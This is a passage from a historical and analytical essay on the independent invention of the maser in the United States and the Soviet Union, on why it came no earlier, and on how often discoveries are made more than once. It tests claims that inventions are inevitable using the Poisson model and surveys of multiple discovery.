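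Weber's June 1953 summary is the only American publication that could have given the Soviet physicists the idea. It appeared after Basov and Prokhorov's talk on a spectroscope and before their first description of a generator. Marshall's essay *The Invention of the Laser*, which Weber read before it was published, says in its account of his paper that feedback could sustain oscillations if it made up for the losses. If that point was Weber's own, he had already published the step that Basov and Prokhorov took next. But no one has shown that they read his paper, which came out in a specialised engineering journal, and they hardly needed it. They already had the inversion and the cavity, and turning an amplifier into a generator was a standard exercise in their laboratory.

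Basov's chronology would rule Weber out. He recalled that he and Prokhorov wrote their paper in early 1953, withdrew it because a power of 2π was missing from the condition for self-excitation, and published it after a year's delay. In his December 1955 review of Basov's thesis, Prokhorov dated Basov's demonstration that a generator was possible to 1952, and two other reviewers repeated that date. These reviews were written much closer to the events than most of the memoirs. But they supported a candidate who had an American rival, and da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov date the paper's first submission to December 1953.

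### Two theories of the same device

The Lebedev Institute's Laboratory of Oscillations, where Basov and Prokhorov worked, belonged to a school the physicist Leonid Mandelstam had founded. Mandelstam had worked in Strasbourg with the radio pioneer Ferdinand Braun. He taught his students in Moscow to use the same mathematics of vibration for radio circuits, optics, acoustics and mechanics.

One of those students, Alexander Andronov, worked out the theory of what he called self-oscillation. A pendulum clock is a standard example. Friction drains energy from the pendulum, but the steady pull of the clock's weight replaces it, so the pendulum keeps swinging. The clock determines the size and rhythm the swing settles into, even if the first push is a little harder or softer. Andronov and two colleagues published a textbook on such systems in 1937, and the school trained its students on clocks,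 musical instruments and vacuum tubes.

In October 1954 Basov and Prokhorov defined the maser as a kind of self-oscillating system. They compared it with a vacuum-tube generator, whose electric circuit has the same function as the maser's cavity. The maser gets its energy from a beam of excited molecules, and only this energy supply was new to the theory, because it had to be described with quantum mechanics.

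The theory is nonlinear, as it must be to explain a maser fully. In a linear theory, gain and loss are both proportional to the stored energy W, so the theory can find the threshold for oscillation but no steady state above it. In a real maser, the beam can supply only limited power, so the gain levels off as W increases. The field stops growing when gain equals loss, which determines its strength in the running maser.

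The Columbia physicists had no such general theory in 1954. In their letter they called the maser an "experimental device" that could serve as a spectrometer, an amplifier or an oscillator. They measured nearly all the properties they reported and calculated only the width of the spectral line, which was later disputed.

Gordon estimated a line width of 4 kilohertz from the time a molecule spends in the cavity. A wave that lasts for a time t has a frequency spread of roughly 1/t, or about 5 kilohertz for a fifth of a millisecond, though the exact figure depends on how one defines the width. The measured lines were 6 to 8 kilohertz wide, but the Columbia physicists were satisfied that their estimate had the right order of magnitude.

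Basov said the estimate showed that the Americans did not understand well enough how their own device worked. His own figure, 7 kilohertz, allowed for molecules that drop to the lower level before they leave the cavity. If the width is inversely proportional to the time a molecule spends in the upper level, going from 4 to 7 kilohertz means that the molecule stays there for a little over half the flight, or about 0.11 milliseconds.

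This agreement with experiment is less impressive than it looks, because Basov had read the measured value before he calculated his own. The dispute is still strong evidence of independence, because physicists who had taken their theory from Columbia's letter would probably have taken the 4 kilohertz figure too. In 1955 Gordon, Zeiger and Townes answered with a more detailed but still linear calculation. They conceded that their equation was not enough once the transitions began to saturate, and promised to treat saturation in a later paper.

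Columbia's physicists could have read the Soviet theory in English. A condensed translation of Andronov's textbook came out at Princeton in 1949 under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, which also funded the physicists at Columbia and convened Townes's group on millimetre waves a year later. Columbia's physicists did not use the theory in 1954, so having it available in English was not enough to make it part of how they worked.

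Both groups also had to defend the maser against the objection that its frequency could not be as narrow as they claimed. Townes (1993), in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, recalls hearing this from Niels Bohr, John von Neumann and Llewellyn Thomas. They reasoned that each molecule spends only a short time in the cavity, so the uncertainty principle must blur the frequency of its radiation. Von Neumann raised the objection at a cocktail party and told Townes about fifteen minutes later that he was right. In Moscow, Basov and Prokhorov discussed the question with many colleagues and with the theorist Lev Landau. Basov recalled that everyone they asked expected the maser's output to be as broad as the spectral line.

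The objectors treated each molecule as a separate source. In an oscillator, each molecule adds its energy in step with an existing wave that outlasts any one molecule, so the output can be far narrower than 4 or 7 kilohertz. Townes thought no engineer would have worried about the objection. He and the Soviet physicists reached the same answer without consulting each other, but they shared an unusual combination of knowledge in radio and quantum physics.

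### What the two groups had in common

Basov and Prokhorov developed their ideas independently, but much of the work they built on came from New York. Their method of sorting a beam of molecules goes back to Harold Hughes, who had worked with Rabi at Columbia. Rabi's group used magnetic fields to manipulate molecular beams. In 1947 Hughes described how to do this with uneven electric fields, and he tried the method on caesium fluoride, the substance Basov and Prokhorov later used in the calculations for their generator. Townes said he thought of using beams because his laboratory was next to a molecular-beam laboratory. Both masers therefore depended on a technique that Columbia physicists had done much to develop.

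In Moscow, Basov and Prokhorov took the reason for using a beam, its sharper spectral lines, from Newell and Dicke's 1951 Princeton proposal. By 1952 several American teams were building or running spectroscopes based on this idea. Basov and Prokhorov reviewed this literature and combined its ideas differently. Hughes and Rabi had detected absorption by counting the molecules that reached the end of the beam, but the Soviet physicists proposed measuring the radiation that came out of the cavity.

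Their most original step was to sort the molecules by energy before they entered the cavity. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov suggest that they did this to make up for a weak microwave source. The summary of the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Nikolai Gennadievich Basov* (1984) also traces the maser to equipment that was not sensitive enough. If this is right, poorer equipment helped the Soviet group, because a group with a good American radar tube had less need to sort its molecules.

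Even the Soviet choice of field was a response to the Americans. Sergei Vavilov, who directed the Lebedev Institute and presided over the Academy of Sciences, suggested microwave spectroscopy to Prokhorov. Stalin had told Soviet scientists in 1946 to overtake and then surpass foreign science, and entering a field that Americans led was a natural way to obey. The American Institute of Physics catalogue entry for a 1984 interview with Prokhorov lists Townes and Walter Gordy beside his switch to spectroscopy. Physicists in Moscow therefore probably knew of Townes as a spectroscopist several years before anyone there knew he was building a maser.

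Military needs also pushed both groups in the same direction. Radar designers in both countries wanted shorter waves and steadier frequencies, and spectroscopists in both used radar hardware. Prokhorov's first dissertation, in 1946, was on stabilizing the frequency of a tube generator, and he also wrote a booklet about radar for general readers. From 1952, about a third of his laboratory's research was classified work on a government order for precise measurements of the magnetism of atomic nuclei. These measurements had some bearing on nuclear physics and so, distantly, on nuclear weapons.

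Basov remembered this differently. He said that he had sensed no military research at the institute, and that he and Prokhorov, unlike the Americans, had not worked on radar during the war. The second point is fair, since Prokhorov was a soldier and Basov a medical assistant in a chemical-defence battalion. But radar could still have shaped their field. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov note that Soviet physicists had reason to play down military links, especially in the 1980s, when they were publicly opposing the American plan for missile defence.

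Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov call the larger pattern convergence. Soviet science had combined state money, large institutes and practical goals since the 1930s, and American science acquired much the same features during and after the Second World War. Some of this likeness came from similar circumstances, such as the experience of building radar, and some from rivals watching and imitating each other. The difference matters for the inevitability claim because, if one side stopped publishing, similar circumstances would still produce the same inventions but imitation would stop.

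### Weber and Townes

The two American inventors had even more in common with each other than with their counterparts in Moscow. Both had worked on military electronics, and both depended on the Navy's interest in microwaves. Weber told Bromberg in an interview that his office at the Bureau of Ships was a few hundred feet from that of Emanuel Piore, an organiser of the Office of Naval Research, who passed him research proposals to fund. Weber also repeatedly read a 1948 review of microwave spectroscopy by Gordy, the other person named in the catalogue entry for Prokhorov.

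Townes reportedly asked Weber for a copy of his paper after the talk at Ottawa in June 1952, so people have sometimes wondered how much Townes owed him. Townes cannot have got the idea from Weber, because his own notes were by then more than a year old and Zeiger and Gordon had been building the maser since the start of the year. The paper was also little help with the machine, since Weber proposed to amplify a wave in ammonia gas, with no beam to supply fresh molecules.

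Nothing suggests that Weber got his idea from Townes either. By his own account he discussed it with nobody before Ottawa, and he submitted his summary in 1951, when Townes had published nothing on the subject. The Harvard inversion of 1950 is a more likely link between them, since Townes drew on it and Weber may have too. If he did, they reached the idea independently of each other, but both relied on the Harvard result.

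### An independent idea and a dependent machine

The Soviet builders had known for months that Columbia's maser worked when they got their own running. They had earlier calculated that no available cavity was good enough for an ordinary beam of caesium fluoride, so for all they knew, years of work on denser beams might not produce a working maser. They learned from Columbia's letter that a beam and a cavity could oscillate with existing equipment.

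The finished Soviet machine also resembled Columbia's more than it resembled the first Soviet plan, which called for caesium fluoride and a cylindrical condenser to sort its molecules. Basov's maser used ammonia, and one reviewer of his thesis mentions its quadrupole condenser, which has four electrodes around the beam. Townes had adopted quadrupole focusing after hearing the German physicist Wolfgang Paul describe it, a month before he thought of the maser. This doesn't prove that Basov copied the American design. Ammonia was the classic substance of the field, and he recalled telling a questioner at a conference that it could be used with a different sorting system. But because Columbia's letter had arrived, nobody can tell how much of the machine the Soviet group would have developed alone.

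Research by the sociologist Harry Collins suggests that written descriptions would have been of little use. In the 1970s he studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had dealt in person with people who already had one working. Collins concluded that much of what it takes to build such a device is tacit knowledge, skill that people do not write down and may not know they have.

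Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov offer the maser as a counterexample. They argue that the Iron Curtain separated the two groups almost as an experimenter would have, but reading journals closely was enough to produce a parallel invention. They are right about the idea of the maser, since Basov and Prokhorov had never met Hughes, Newell or Dicke but combined their published work into something none of the three had proposed.

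The maser is a less severe test of Collins's finding when it comes to building the machine. The Soviet physicists had been building microwave equipment for years and had their own theory, so they never had to rely only on someone else's description. They may also have met someone from Columbia before they finished. Prokhorov discussed the device with Townes in England in April 1955, and no one has established whether the first Soviet maser ran before or after that. Collins's finding was also about copying a device, whereas an inventor who works out a design from the principles picks up much of the necessary skill along the way.

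### How many trials?

Townes counted three places where the idea arose, "apparently independently", and added that all the people involved were microwave spectroscopists. That count is right for judging whether others would have had the idea if Townes alone had kept quiet. Weber had at least part of the idea before Townes did, and the Moscow group had it after him. Neither had his help, although both drew on a literature he had contributed to.

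But we learn little about the odds by counting only the people who succeeded, because most of those who had the prerequisites did not have the idea. Several American teams had beam spectroscopes by 1952, and many more laboratories worked on microwaves and molecules, with the same journals as Moscow and often better tubes. As far as the histories record, none of them proposed a maser in those years. When Townes showed visitors his apparatus, they called it a cute idea and forgot about it, and nobody outside his group tried to build one.

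Only Columbia built a working maser independently. Microwave spectroscopy, the field in which all three inventors worked, was also developed independently only once, in the United States. Soviet physicists took it up because Americans had shown that it was worth doing, so we cannot infer from this episode whether they would have developed it on their own.

If the Americans had kept their spectroscopy secret, physicists in Moscow would have lacked Hughes's electric fields, the Princeton argument for beams and much of their reason for taking up spectroscopy. They would still have had Einstein's theory, their own theory of oscillations, their radar tubes and the need for shorter waves. Rabi's magnetic method had been in print since before the war, so someone in Moscow might have worked out an electric version. But in 1951 Prokhorov still hoped that a stronger accelerator could supply short waves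 for research, and without American work to catch up with, he might well have kept trying to produce them that way. A Soviet maser would probably have come later than 1955, but the record doesn't show how much later.

Secrecy would also have slowed the Americans. Weber had left the Navy by the time he had his idea, and he learned spectroscopy from an open journal. Townes learned how to focus the beam from a visitor from Bonn. The Soviets kept one part of their work secret, the January 1953 talk, but Columbia had a working oscillator fifteen months later without it.

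## Why was the maser not invented in the 1930s?

Weber, Townes and the Moscow physicists all thought of the maser within about five years of one another, but most of the physics behind it had been published by 1928. If inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites, another prerequisite must have been missing until the late 1940s.

### What physicists knew before the war

In the 1920s physicists called stimulated emission "negative absorption", and several of them saw that it could strengthen a beam. *Valentin A. Fabrikant* (Lukishova, 2010) quotes two of them. In 1924 the American physicist Richard Tolman wrote that molecules in a higher state could drop to a lower one in a way that reinforces the beam. A year later the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers wrote that light passing through many excited atoms would increase in intensity. Kramers was describing amplification by stimulated emission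 26 years before Townes thought of the maser in Franklin Park, but neither he nor Tolman seems to have suggested building a device.

Experiments followed in Germany. The net absorption of light by a gas, after subtracting stimulated emission, is proportional to:

- N₁ × (1 − N₂g₁/N₁g₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of atoms in the lower and upper levels, and g₁ and g₂ are the numbers of quantum states in each level. The same expression determines how strongly a gas bends light of nearly the right wavelength, so physicists can use the bending to estimate how many atoms are excited. In 1928 Rudolf Ladenburg and Hans Kopfermann did this with neon in an electric discharge, and found that the second term grew as they raised the current. In a footnote, they pointed out that the sign would reverse only if N₂g₁ exceeded N₁g₂, which is the condition for a population inversion, and that this would take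 "a special selective excitation".

Nobody seems to have acted on the footnote. It appeared in a journal of physical chemistry, and Ladenburg left it out of his 1933 review of the subject. Historians noticed it only after the laser had been invented.

At least one person in Ladenburg's circle thought of an amplifier. S. Levy had worked with Ladenburg on the neon experiments, then fled Nazi Germany for the Soviet Union. In 1936–37 he taught Ginzburg, the theorist who later reviewed Basov's thesis. Ginzburg told Townes in a letter that, according to Levy, if you create an overpopulation of the higher levels, "you will obtain an amplifier", and the only problem was how hard this was to do. Townes published the story in 2005, nearly seventy years after the conversation, so the wording may owe something to hindsight. But the substance is plausible, because Levy knew Ladenburg's work at first hand.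 Levy's Soviet employers dismissed him in 1937 because he had come from Germany, and he left for the United States.

### Valentin Fabrikant

Valentin Fabrikant got further than Levy, and left a written record. He studied the light from gas discharges at the All-Union Electrotechnical Institute in Moscow. In 1939 he defended a doctoral thesis at the Lebedev Institute, where Basov and Prokhorov later worked. In one section of the thesis, he proposed to prove directly that negative absorption exists by getting more light out of a gas than went in. This requires the same inversion as in the German footnote. He cited several of Ladenburg's papers, but did not know of the one containing that footnote.

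He also saw that raising the current would never be enough, because a strong current at best gives the atoms the same distribution as a very hot gas, which is never inverted. He proposed adding a molecular gas, whose molecules would collide with atoms in the lower level and remove them from that level. He thought this was realistic but difficult.

Fabrikant wanted to prove a point of physics, and he didn't mention any use for an amplifier in the section. Lukishova, who trained under Prokhorov and worked partly from papers supplied by Fabrikant's family, suspects that Fabrikant did not consider the section important. That is probably right, because he left the idea out of his list of the thesis's main results and out of a review he published in 1947. His biographer Pogrebysskaya read the shorthand record of the defence and thinks that the examiners overlooked the section.

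After the war he took up the problem again with a colleague, F. A. Butaeva, and by 1950 they were trying to produce negative absorption in the laboratory. In 1951 his former student M. M. Vudynsky pointed out that the effect could be useful. On 26 June 1951, exactly two months after Townes's morning in the park, the three applied for a Soviet patent on a method of amplifying ultraviolet, visible, infrared and radio waves.

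According to the application, a beam crossing a layer of inverted gas of thickness L would grow by a factor of e^(|K|L), where K is the gas's absorption coefficient, which an inversion makes negative. Because the growth is so steep, the inventors recommended sending the beam through the same gas repeatedly. They gave three ways to produce the inversion:

- shine an auxiliary light on the gas to lift atoms to chosen levels
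- pass a current through it and add impurities that empty the lower levels
- vary the current, so that ions and electrons recombine into the upper levels

The claim covered radio waves, so Townes should probably have counted four places where the idea arose, not three. But Fabrikant's group, like Weber, proposed an amplifier, and their worked example was for light.

The patent office sent the application for security clearance in September 1951 and rejected it in June 1955. In December 1958 it called the rejection a mistake, declassified the application and approved it. By then Townes and his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow had published their own design for a laser. Lukishova gives no reason for the rejection.

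In 1963 the inventors stated that a seminar at Fabrikant's university had discussed the application in February 1951. In November 1951 Fabrikant initiated a meeting at the Academy of Sciences to interest other scientists in the problem. Basov and Prokhorov could therefore have heard of the idea, but Lukishova reports no sign that they did, and neither do da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov.

Fabrikant and Butaeva's experiments failed, but nobody found out for years. They began with caesium vapour lit by helium lamps. As the lamps grew brighter, the relative strengths of the caesium lines changed in the right direction, but by so much that the two physicists distrusted the result. They then tried a discharge in mercury vapour and hydrogen, where the hydrogen was supposed to empty mercury's lower levels. A tube 36 centimetres long seemed to amplify green and blue mercury light by about 10%. If that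 gain had been real and the glass had lost no light, two mirrors that each reflected more than 91% of the light would have turned the tube into a laser.

Physicists at Oxford repeated the mercury experiment in 1961, and at first they too measured a gain of the expected size. Then they found that their light detector's output rose more than in proportion to the light falling on it, so a beam added to the discharge's own glow registered as brighter than the same beam alone. Bell Laboratories had similar trouble with argon, so the mistake was easy to make. Nobody has shown that Fabrikant and Butaeva also made it, but it is the most likely explanation for the gain they reported. In a 1961 paper on the theory, Fabrikant cited an American gas laser but did not mention his own experiments.

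Fabrikant later received Soviet honours, including a diploma in 1964 for the discovery. *Valentin Aleksandrovich Fabrikant* (Biberman, 1968), a tribute for his sixtieth birthday, calls him the first to point out that an inversion was possible. That is too generous, given the footnote of 1928, but he seems to have been the first to publish a practical proposal for amplifying light this way. His thesis appeared in his institute's proceedings in 1940, and the idea then went unused for a decade.

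### Did the maser have to wait for radar?

| Prerequisite | Earliest date | In place by 1939? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of stimulated emission | 1916–17 | Yes |
| Statement that excited atoms can amplify | 1924–25 | Yes |
| Condition for an inversion | 1928 | Yes, but hardly anyone knew it |
| Theory of self-sustaining oscillators | Textbook in 1937 | Yes |
| Steering molecular beams with fields | Late 1930s with magnetic fields, 1947 with Hughes's electric method | Partly |
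| Waves short enough for ammonia | 1934 | Only from home-made tubes |
| Cheap microwave sources, waveguides and detectors | About 1945 | No |
| Peacetime military funding for radar laboratories | 1946 | No |
| An inversion in the laboratory | 1950 | No |

The war produced most of what was missing in 1939, and da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov conclude that the maser became possible only afterwards. Even failures in radar helped. When American engineers shortened the radar wavelength from 3 centimetres to 1.25, water vapour absorbed the waves and the range fell from at least 75 miles to about 15, according to Invention & Technology. Townes (2010), in *Development of the physics of microwaves*, recalls that Bell Laboratories had assigned him to a radar of about that wavelength. While studying the absorption, he realized how precisely microwaves could measure molecules. He started with ammonia after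 the war, and later chose it for the maser because he knew the molecule and had the equipment.

Other physicists used their wartime experience in much the same way. Invention & Technology quotes one pioneer who wrote in 1948 that he knew of a single paper on microwave spectroscopy from before the war and at least 100 since.

The prewar paper was presumably the one Claud Cleeton and Neal Williams published in 1934, and it is a problem for the radar explanation. According to Marshall's essay, infrared measurements had suggested that ammonia should absorb waves of about a centimetre. Cleeton and Williams, at the University of Michigan, borrowed magnetrons (a type of microwave tube) from Westinghouse, but the waves were too long, so they built smaller copies and found the absorption where they expected it. The Columbia maser used the same ammonia transition twenty years later. Japan had short-wave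 tubes too. *Development of THz wave oscillation and its application to molecular sciences*, by a researcher from Tohoku University, credits K. Okabe with new tubes from 1927 onwards that set a long-standing record for high frequency.

So physicists could produce the necessary waves without radar. In principle, a maser doesn't need a separate microwave source, because it generates microwaves itself. But building one in the 1930s would have been very hard. The first ammonia maser produced at most about a hundredth of a microwatt, and a cavity with a quality factor of 10,000 has to match the molecule's frequency to about one part in 10,000. A physicist would want a steady generator to tune the cavity and a sensitive receiver to detect the signal, and engineers greatly improved both during the war. Marshall blames the state of microwave technology for the field's dormancy after 1934.

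The need for radar technology therefore explains well why nobody built a maser before the war, but it explains less well why hardly anyone proposed one, since Levy and Fabrikant had thought of amplification without radar.

### Did nobody put the pieces together?

The laser is a better test of whether the ideas alone were enough, because it doesn't need microwave equipment. Townes and the American Institute of Physics both thought it could perhaps have come much earlier. In *The first laser*, Townes asks why nobody had invented it by about 1930, when at least some people understood all the necessary physics.

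In his 1993 lecture, Townes discussed why the maser was not invented earlier. None of the individual ideas was new, he said, but engineers knew about resonators and amplifiers and had never heard of stimulated emission, while the physicists who knew about stimulated emission had little interest in amplifiers. In *Ideas and stumbling blocks in quantum electronics*, Townes (1984) concludes that quantum physics and electrical engineering probably came together later than they might have because people in each field did not know enough about the other.

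Townes also gave the war much of the credit. In a 1968 essay in *Science*, he wrote that the maser grew out of microwave spectroscopy, which had grown out of wartime electronics. These views are compatible if the war contributed mainly by training people. Physicists who had spent years building radar returned to their universities knowing both fields.

This explanation is hard to apply to Moscow, because Mandelstam's school had combined radio engineering with fundamental physics since before the war. Its members worked at the institute where Fabrikant defended his thesis, and Prokhorov began his graduate studies there in the same year. Fabrikant had studied with Mandelstam, who was ready to hire him in 1930. Then the authorities arrested Fabrikant's father, and Vavilov, who could not take Fabrikant on at the Lebedev Institute, found him a technician's job at the electrotechnical institute.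 Mandelstam also ran a theoretical laboratory there. But according to Pogrebysskaya, Mandelstam and his collaborator Nikolai Papaleksi were unable to attend the thesis defence.

A physicist from that school who heard of a gas that amplifies would naturally have asked what happens with feedback, but it seems that nobody did. Having both kinds of knowledge in one institute was not enough to produce a maser. This may have been bad luck, or perhaps nobody in 1939 wanted a new kind of oscillator badly enough to look for one in a thesis on lamps.

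The evidence also does not fully support the claim that scientists could have built a laser in the 1930s. Fabrikant and Butaeva knew the condition for amplification and had several sensible ways of reaching it, but they worked for about seven years without success. Even after Schawlow and Townes published their design in 1958, well-funded laboratories did not build a working laser until 1960. Finding a suitable substance and a way to excite it was a large part of the work. Other physicists did later make lasers from both caesium and mercury vapour, though they excited the mercury with light instead of a discharge, so Fabrikant's choices of substance were not hopeless. A group that started in 1930 might have succeeded, but probably not quickly.

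### When was the maser ripe?

The claim that an invention arrives when its prerequisites are ready predicts almost nothing if the prerequisites can be chosen afterward. Someone who knows that the maser arrived in 1954 can point to surplus radar, military money, physicists with engineering experience or the Harvard inversion, all of which came shortly before. Any invention can be made to look on time this way. Counting from the Harvard inversion, Columbia's oscillator took only four years. Judged by the science alone, the maser was ready to be invented in 1928, when the condition for inversion was in print, or in 1934, when Cleeton and Williams had measured the ammonia line, which makes the oscillator 20 to 26 years late.

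The prerequisites for the maser also depend on the route to its invention. Clouds of water molecules in space act as natural masers, and Townes thought that radio astronomers had equipment sensitive enough to find them before anyone built a maser, if they had looked at the right frequencies. Someone might then have tried to copy the effect in a laboratory. That route would have required a radio telescope but not Purcell and Pound's crystal.

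A version of the inevitability claim that could be tested beforehand would call an invention ripe when:

- its operating principle is in print
- all its components are on sale or in use in several laboratories
- at least three independent groups have money to pursue what the device would do

The prediction would be that if any one of these groups abstains, another will have a working device within ten years. The numbers are arbitrary, and anyone may choose others if they do so before knowing the outcome. If ten years pass without a device, the claim has failed in that case.

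"Working device" also needs a definition. The historian Aitken, quoted in Physics Today's *The birth of the laser*, argued that invention is a long process with many contributors, and that patent law biases people towards seeing it as an act. For the maser, the obvious choice is to count it as working from its first oscillation.

By these rules the maser was not ripe in 1939, because the components were scarce and probably fewer than three funded groups were looking for new ways to generate short waves. It was ripe by about 1950, and the Soviet machine of 1955 would have met the deadline if Columbia had abstained, provided that Moscow could have built it without Columbia's letter. This only weakly supports the rules, since it is easy to write conditions that fit a known case. In a fair test, someone would date the prerequisites of many inventions without knowing when, or whether, each invention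 was made.

Money belongs on the list, because forecasts that ignore it would predict inventions too early. The Tohoku researcher recalls having an idea for a semiconductor laser in 1957 but finding no support in Japan for the experiment. Five years later, five groups reported success, and by this account all of them had military contracts. Money also determines who is available to have ideas. In an interview reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, Townes remembers able physicists from the California Institute of Technology who taught in high schools in the 1930s because universities had no jobs for them. A forecaster can count budgets, posts and contracts before an invention appears.

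Demand is harder to measure, since few people want a device they can't yet imagine. In his 1968 essay Townes describes how Bell Laboratories, Westinghouse and RCA took up microwave spectroscopy after the war. Within a few years Westinghouse and RCA had dropped it, and Bell had cut it back to one senior scientist. The maser came out of the same field two or three years later. Bell's patent department at first declined to patent the laser, on the grounds that light had never been much use for communication. A survey in 1950 would have found strong demand for shorter radio waves and none for a maser. The relevant demand is therefore for what the device does, but even this is an imperfect guide, because the ammonia maser did not provide the millimetre waves the Navy wanted.

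The claim that an invention is inevitable is more believable if it includes money and demand as conditions, but it is then a weaker argument against restraint. Governments and companies decide every year what to fund, while nobody can easily take back a published principle. The maser best fits the claim that an invention comes soon when several groups have the money and the motive to look for it, and a decision to hold back can change both.

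## How often is a discovery made more than once?

The maser had at least two independent origins, or four on a generous count that includes Weber and Fabrikant. Sociologists have collected examples of discoveries made independently more than once for over a century, but for most of that time hardly anyone counted the discoveries made only once. Both counts are needed to work out how often discoveries are repeated and whether the maser is typical.

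### The case for multiples

Ogburn and Thomas published the best-known list of independently repeated discoveries in 1922. It has 148 cases, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist. One of their examples was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Railways and electric motors already existed, so Ogburn and Thomas thought somebody was bound to combine them.

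*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) traces the idea that discoveries are made independently more than once back through Macaulay, Comte, Engels and many others. Merton remarked that this history confirmed the hypothesis, since people had kept arriving at it independently.

Merton had gone further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are multiples in principle and that singletons are the "residual cases, requiring special explanation", a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay from the University of Turku. Others had treated multiples as coincidences that needed explaining. On Merton's view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would have made if someone had not published it first. Once the result is in print, they drop the work, and no record remains that they would have succeeded. Henry Cavendish left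 many discoveries unpublished, and later scientists made them again. Scientists also worry a great deal about being first, which would be odd if they had no rivals. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

Scientists' worry that someone else will publish first is evidence that discoveries are often made more than once, but only for the problems they worry about. Someone working on a question that nobody else cares about has no reason to rush. And nobody can check whether a particular discovery made only once would later have been made independently, because its publication reveals the result to everyone else.

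Kevin Kelly used these lists in *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, to argue that technology develops along a largely fixed path. Others now apply this argument to AI. Kelly also used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. He found that they appeared in nearly the same order in all three regions, with a correlation of 0.93.

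But two regions can invent the same things in the same order thousands of years apart. Troeng's catalogue also includes only innovations that three regions had made, so it cannot show how often one of those regions missed an innovation. The Americas are a better test, because Troeng did not require an innovation to have appeared there. He found 22 of the 53 there. Archaeologists have surely missed some, but that is still a low share of innovations that the three other regions had all made.

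Kelly concedes that only the general concept of an invention is inevitable, not its specific form. He borrows an estimate from the inventor Danny Hillis that for every invention that catches on, up to ten thousand people think of the possibility, a thousand see how it might work, a hundred settle the details and ten build a working device. The numbers are guesses, but the maser's history follows the same pattern, since several people had the idea and only one machine was built without knowledge of another. A group that withholds a working device is therefore at a stage where it has the fewest rivals.

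### Are the listed inventions the same?

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that such lists confuse a class of inventions with a particular invention. Ogburn and Thomas named five men with claims to the steamboat, but James Rumsey's boat moved by squirting water from its stern, while Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. The historian Edward Constant made a similar point in 1978 about steam turbines. Gustaf de Laval's turbine spun a single wheel at very high speed, while Charles Parsons's let the steam expand through many wheels in turn. If Parsons had kept his design secret, de Laval's would have been a poor substitute in a power station.

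Anyone who describes inventions broadly enough will find multiple inventors everywhere. Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and treats them all as attempts at one generic light bulb. The maser has four originators if the word means any proposal to amplify waves by stimulated emission, and two if it means an oscillator fed by a beam of sorted molecules. Whoever is counting can choose the description after seeing the result, and the same problem arises in deciding when an invention was ripe.

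Kelly describes the historian Spencer Weart's work on the four-factor formula, which physicists used to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States found the formula separately, under strict secrecy. Their versions differed in notation and assumptions, and only two teams made it part of their experiments. Kelly takes the six discoveries as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable, but they are good evidence only that it was inevitable after 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission and told the world. That discovery led to all six teams' work, so the teams' results tell us little about what would have happened if the chemists had kept quiet.

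Schmookler and Constant are right about many entries, but how much this matters depends on what the list is used for. For a group considering whether to withhold an invention, a second invention counts if it does the same job, even if it differs from the first.

### How many multiples would chance produce?

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men, each of whom reaches up and grabs one at random. Several men will grab some of the apples, and nobody will touch others. If λ is the average number of men per apple, the share of apples that exactly k men grab is close to:

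- λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently. With an average of one hand per apple, 37% of the apples are reached by no one, 37% by one person, and 26% by two or more. So 63% of the possible discoveries are made, and 42% of those are multiples. Multiples can therefore be common even when more than a third of possible discoveries remain unmade.

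The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists of multiples, 1,546 cases by Kelly's account, and found that the numbers of doublets, triplets and so on followed a Poisson distribution. Kelly took this as support for inevitability, because it suggested that discoverers were interchangeable. But interchangeable discoverers can still miss many discoveries, just as men who grab apples at random leave a third of them on the tree. For only 1% of possible discoveries to go unmade under a Poisson distribution, each would have to be made about 4.6 times on average, and 95% of the discoveries that occurred would be multiples.

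Real lists suggest a much lower average. In a Poisson distribution with average λ, the ratio of triplets to doublets is λ/3, of quadruplets to triplets λ/4, and of quintuplets to quadruplets λ/5. Merton's list had 179 doublets, 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 6 quintuplets. The doublets and triplets imply an average of 0.85, the triplets and quadruplets 1.33, and the quadruplets and quintuplets 1.76. An average of about one is a fair summary, but the three figures should be roughly equal if every discovery were equally easy to make.

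They probably rise because some discoveries attract far more people than others, although historians may also be more likely to notice a triplet than a doublet. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries average 0.2 successes each and the other half average 1.8. The overall average is still one, but the uneven attention raises the share of possible discoveries that go unmade from 37% to 49%, and the share of made discoveries that are multiples from 42% to 55%.

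The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner raised a different objection in 1983, that news of a discovery discourages others from making it again, so the successes are not independent of each other as a simple Poisson model assumes they are. This is clearly true of any discovery that people hear about. The estimate of unmade discoveries is also uncertain, because there is no list of them to check it against. Models with different assumptions can produce the same proportions of doublets and triplets but different estimates of how many discoveries were missed.

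Price's model also leaves out time. The 37% of apples left on the tree after one round could be picked in the next, so that figure is not the share of discoveries that nobody would ever make. Estimating a delay requires a yearly rate of discovery.

### What researchers have measured

Estimating how often discoveries are made more than once requires a sample chosen without regard to whether each discovery had multiple independent discoverers. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts.

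The oldest source is a survey of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom carried out in the spring of 1966. Clancy puts the number of scientists at 1,947 and Kelly at 1,718, but both report that over 60% had seen someone else publish their result first at least once. Kelly calls such experiences the norm, but they can be common over a career even when the risk on each project is small. A scientist who faces a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

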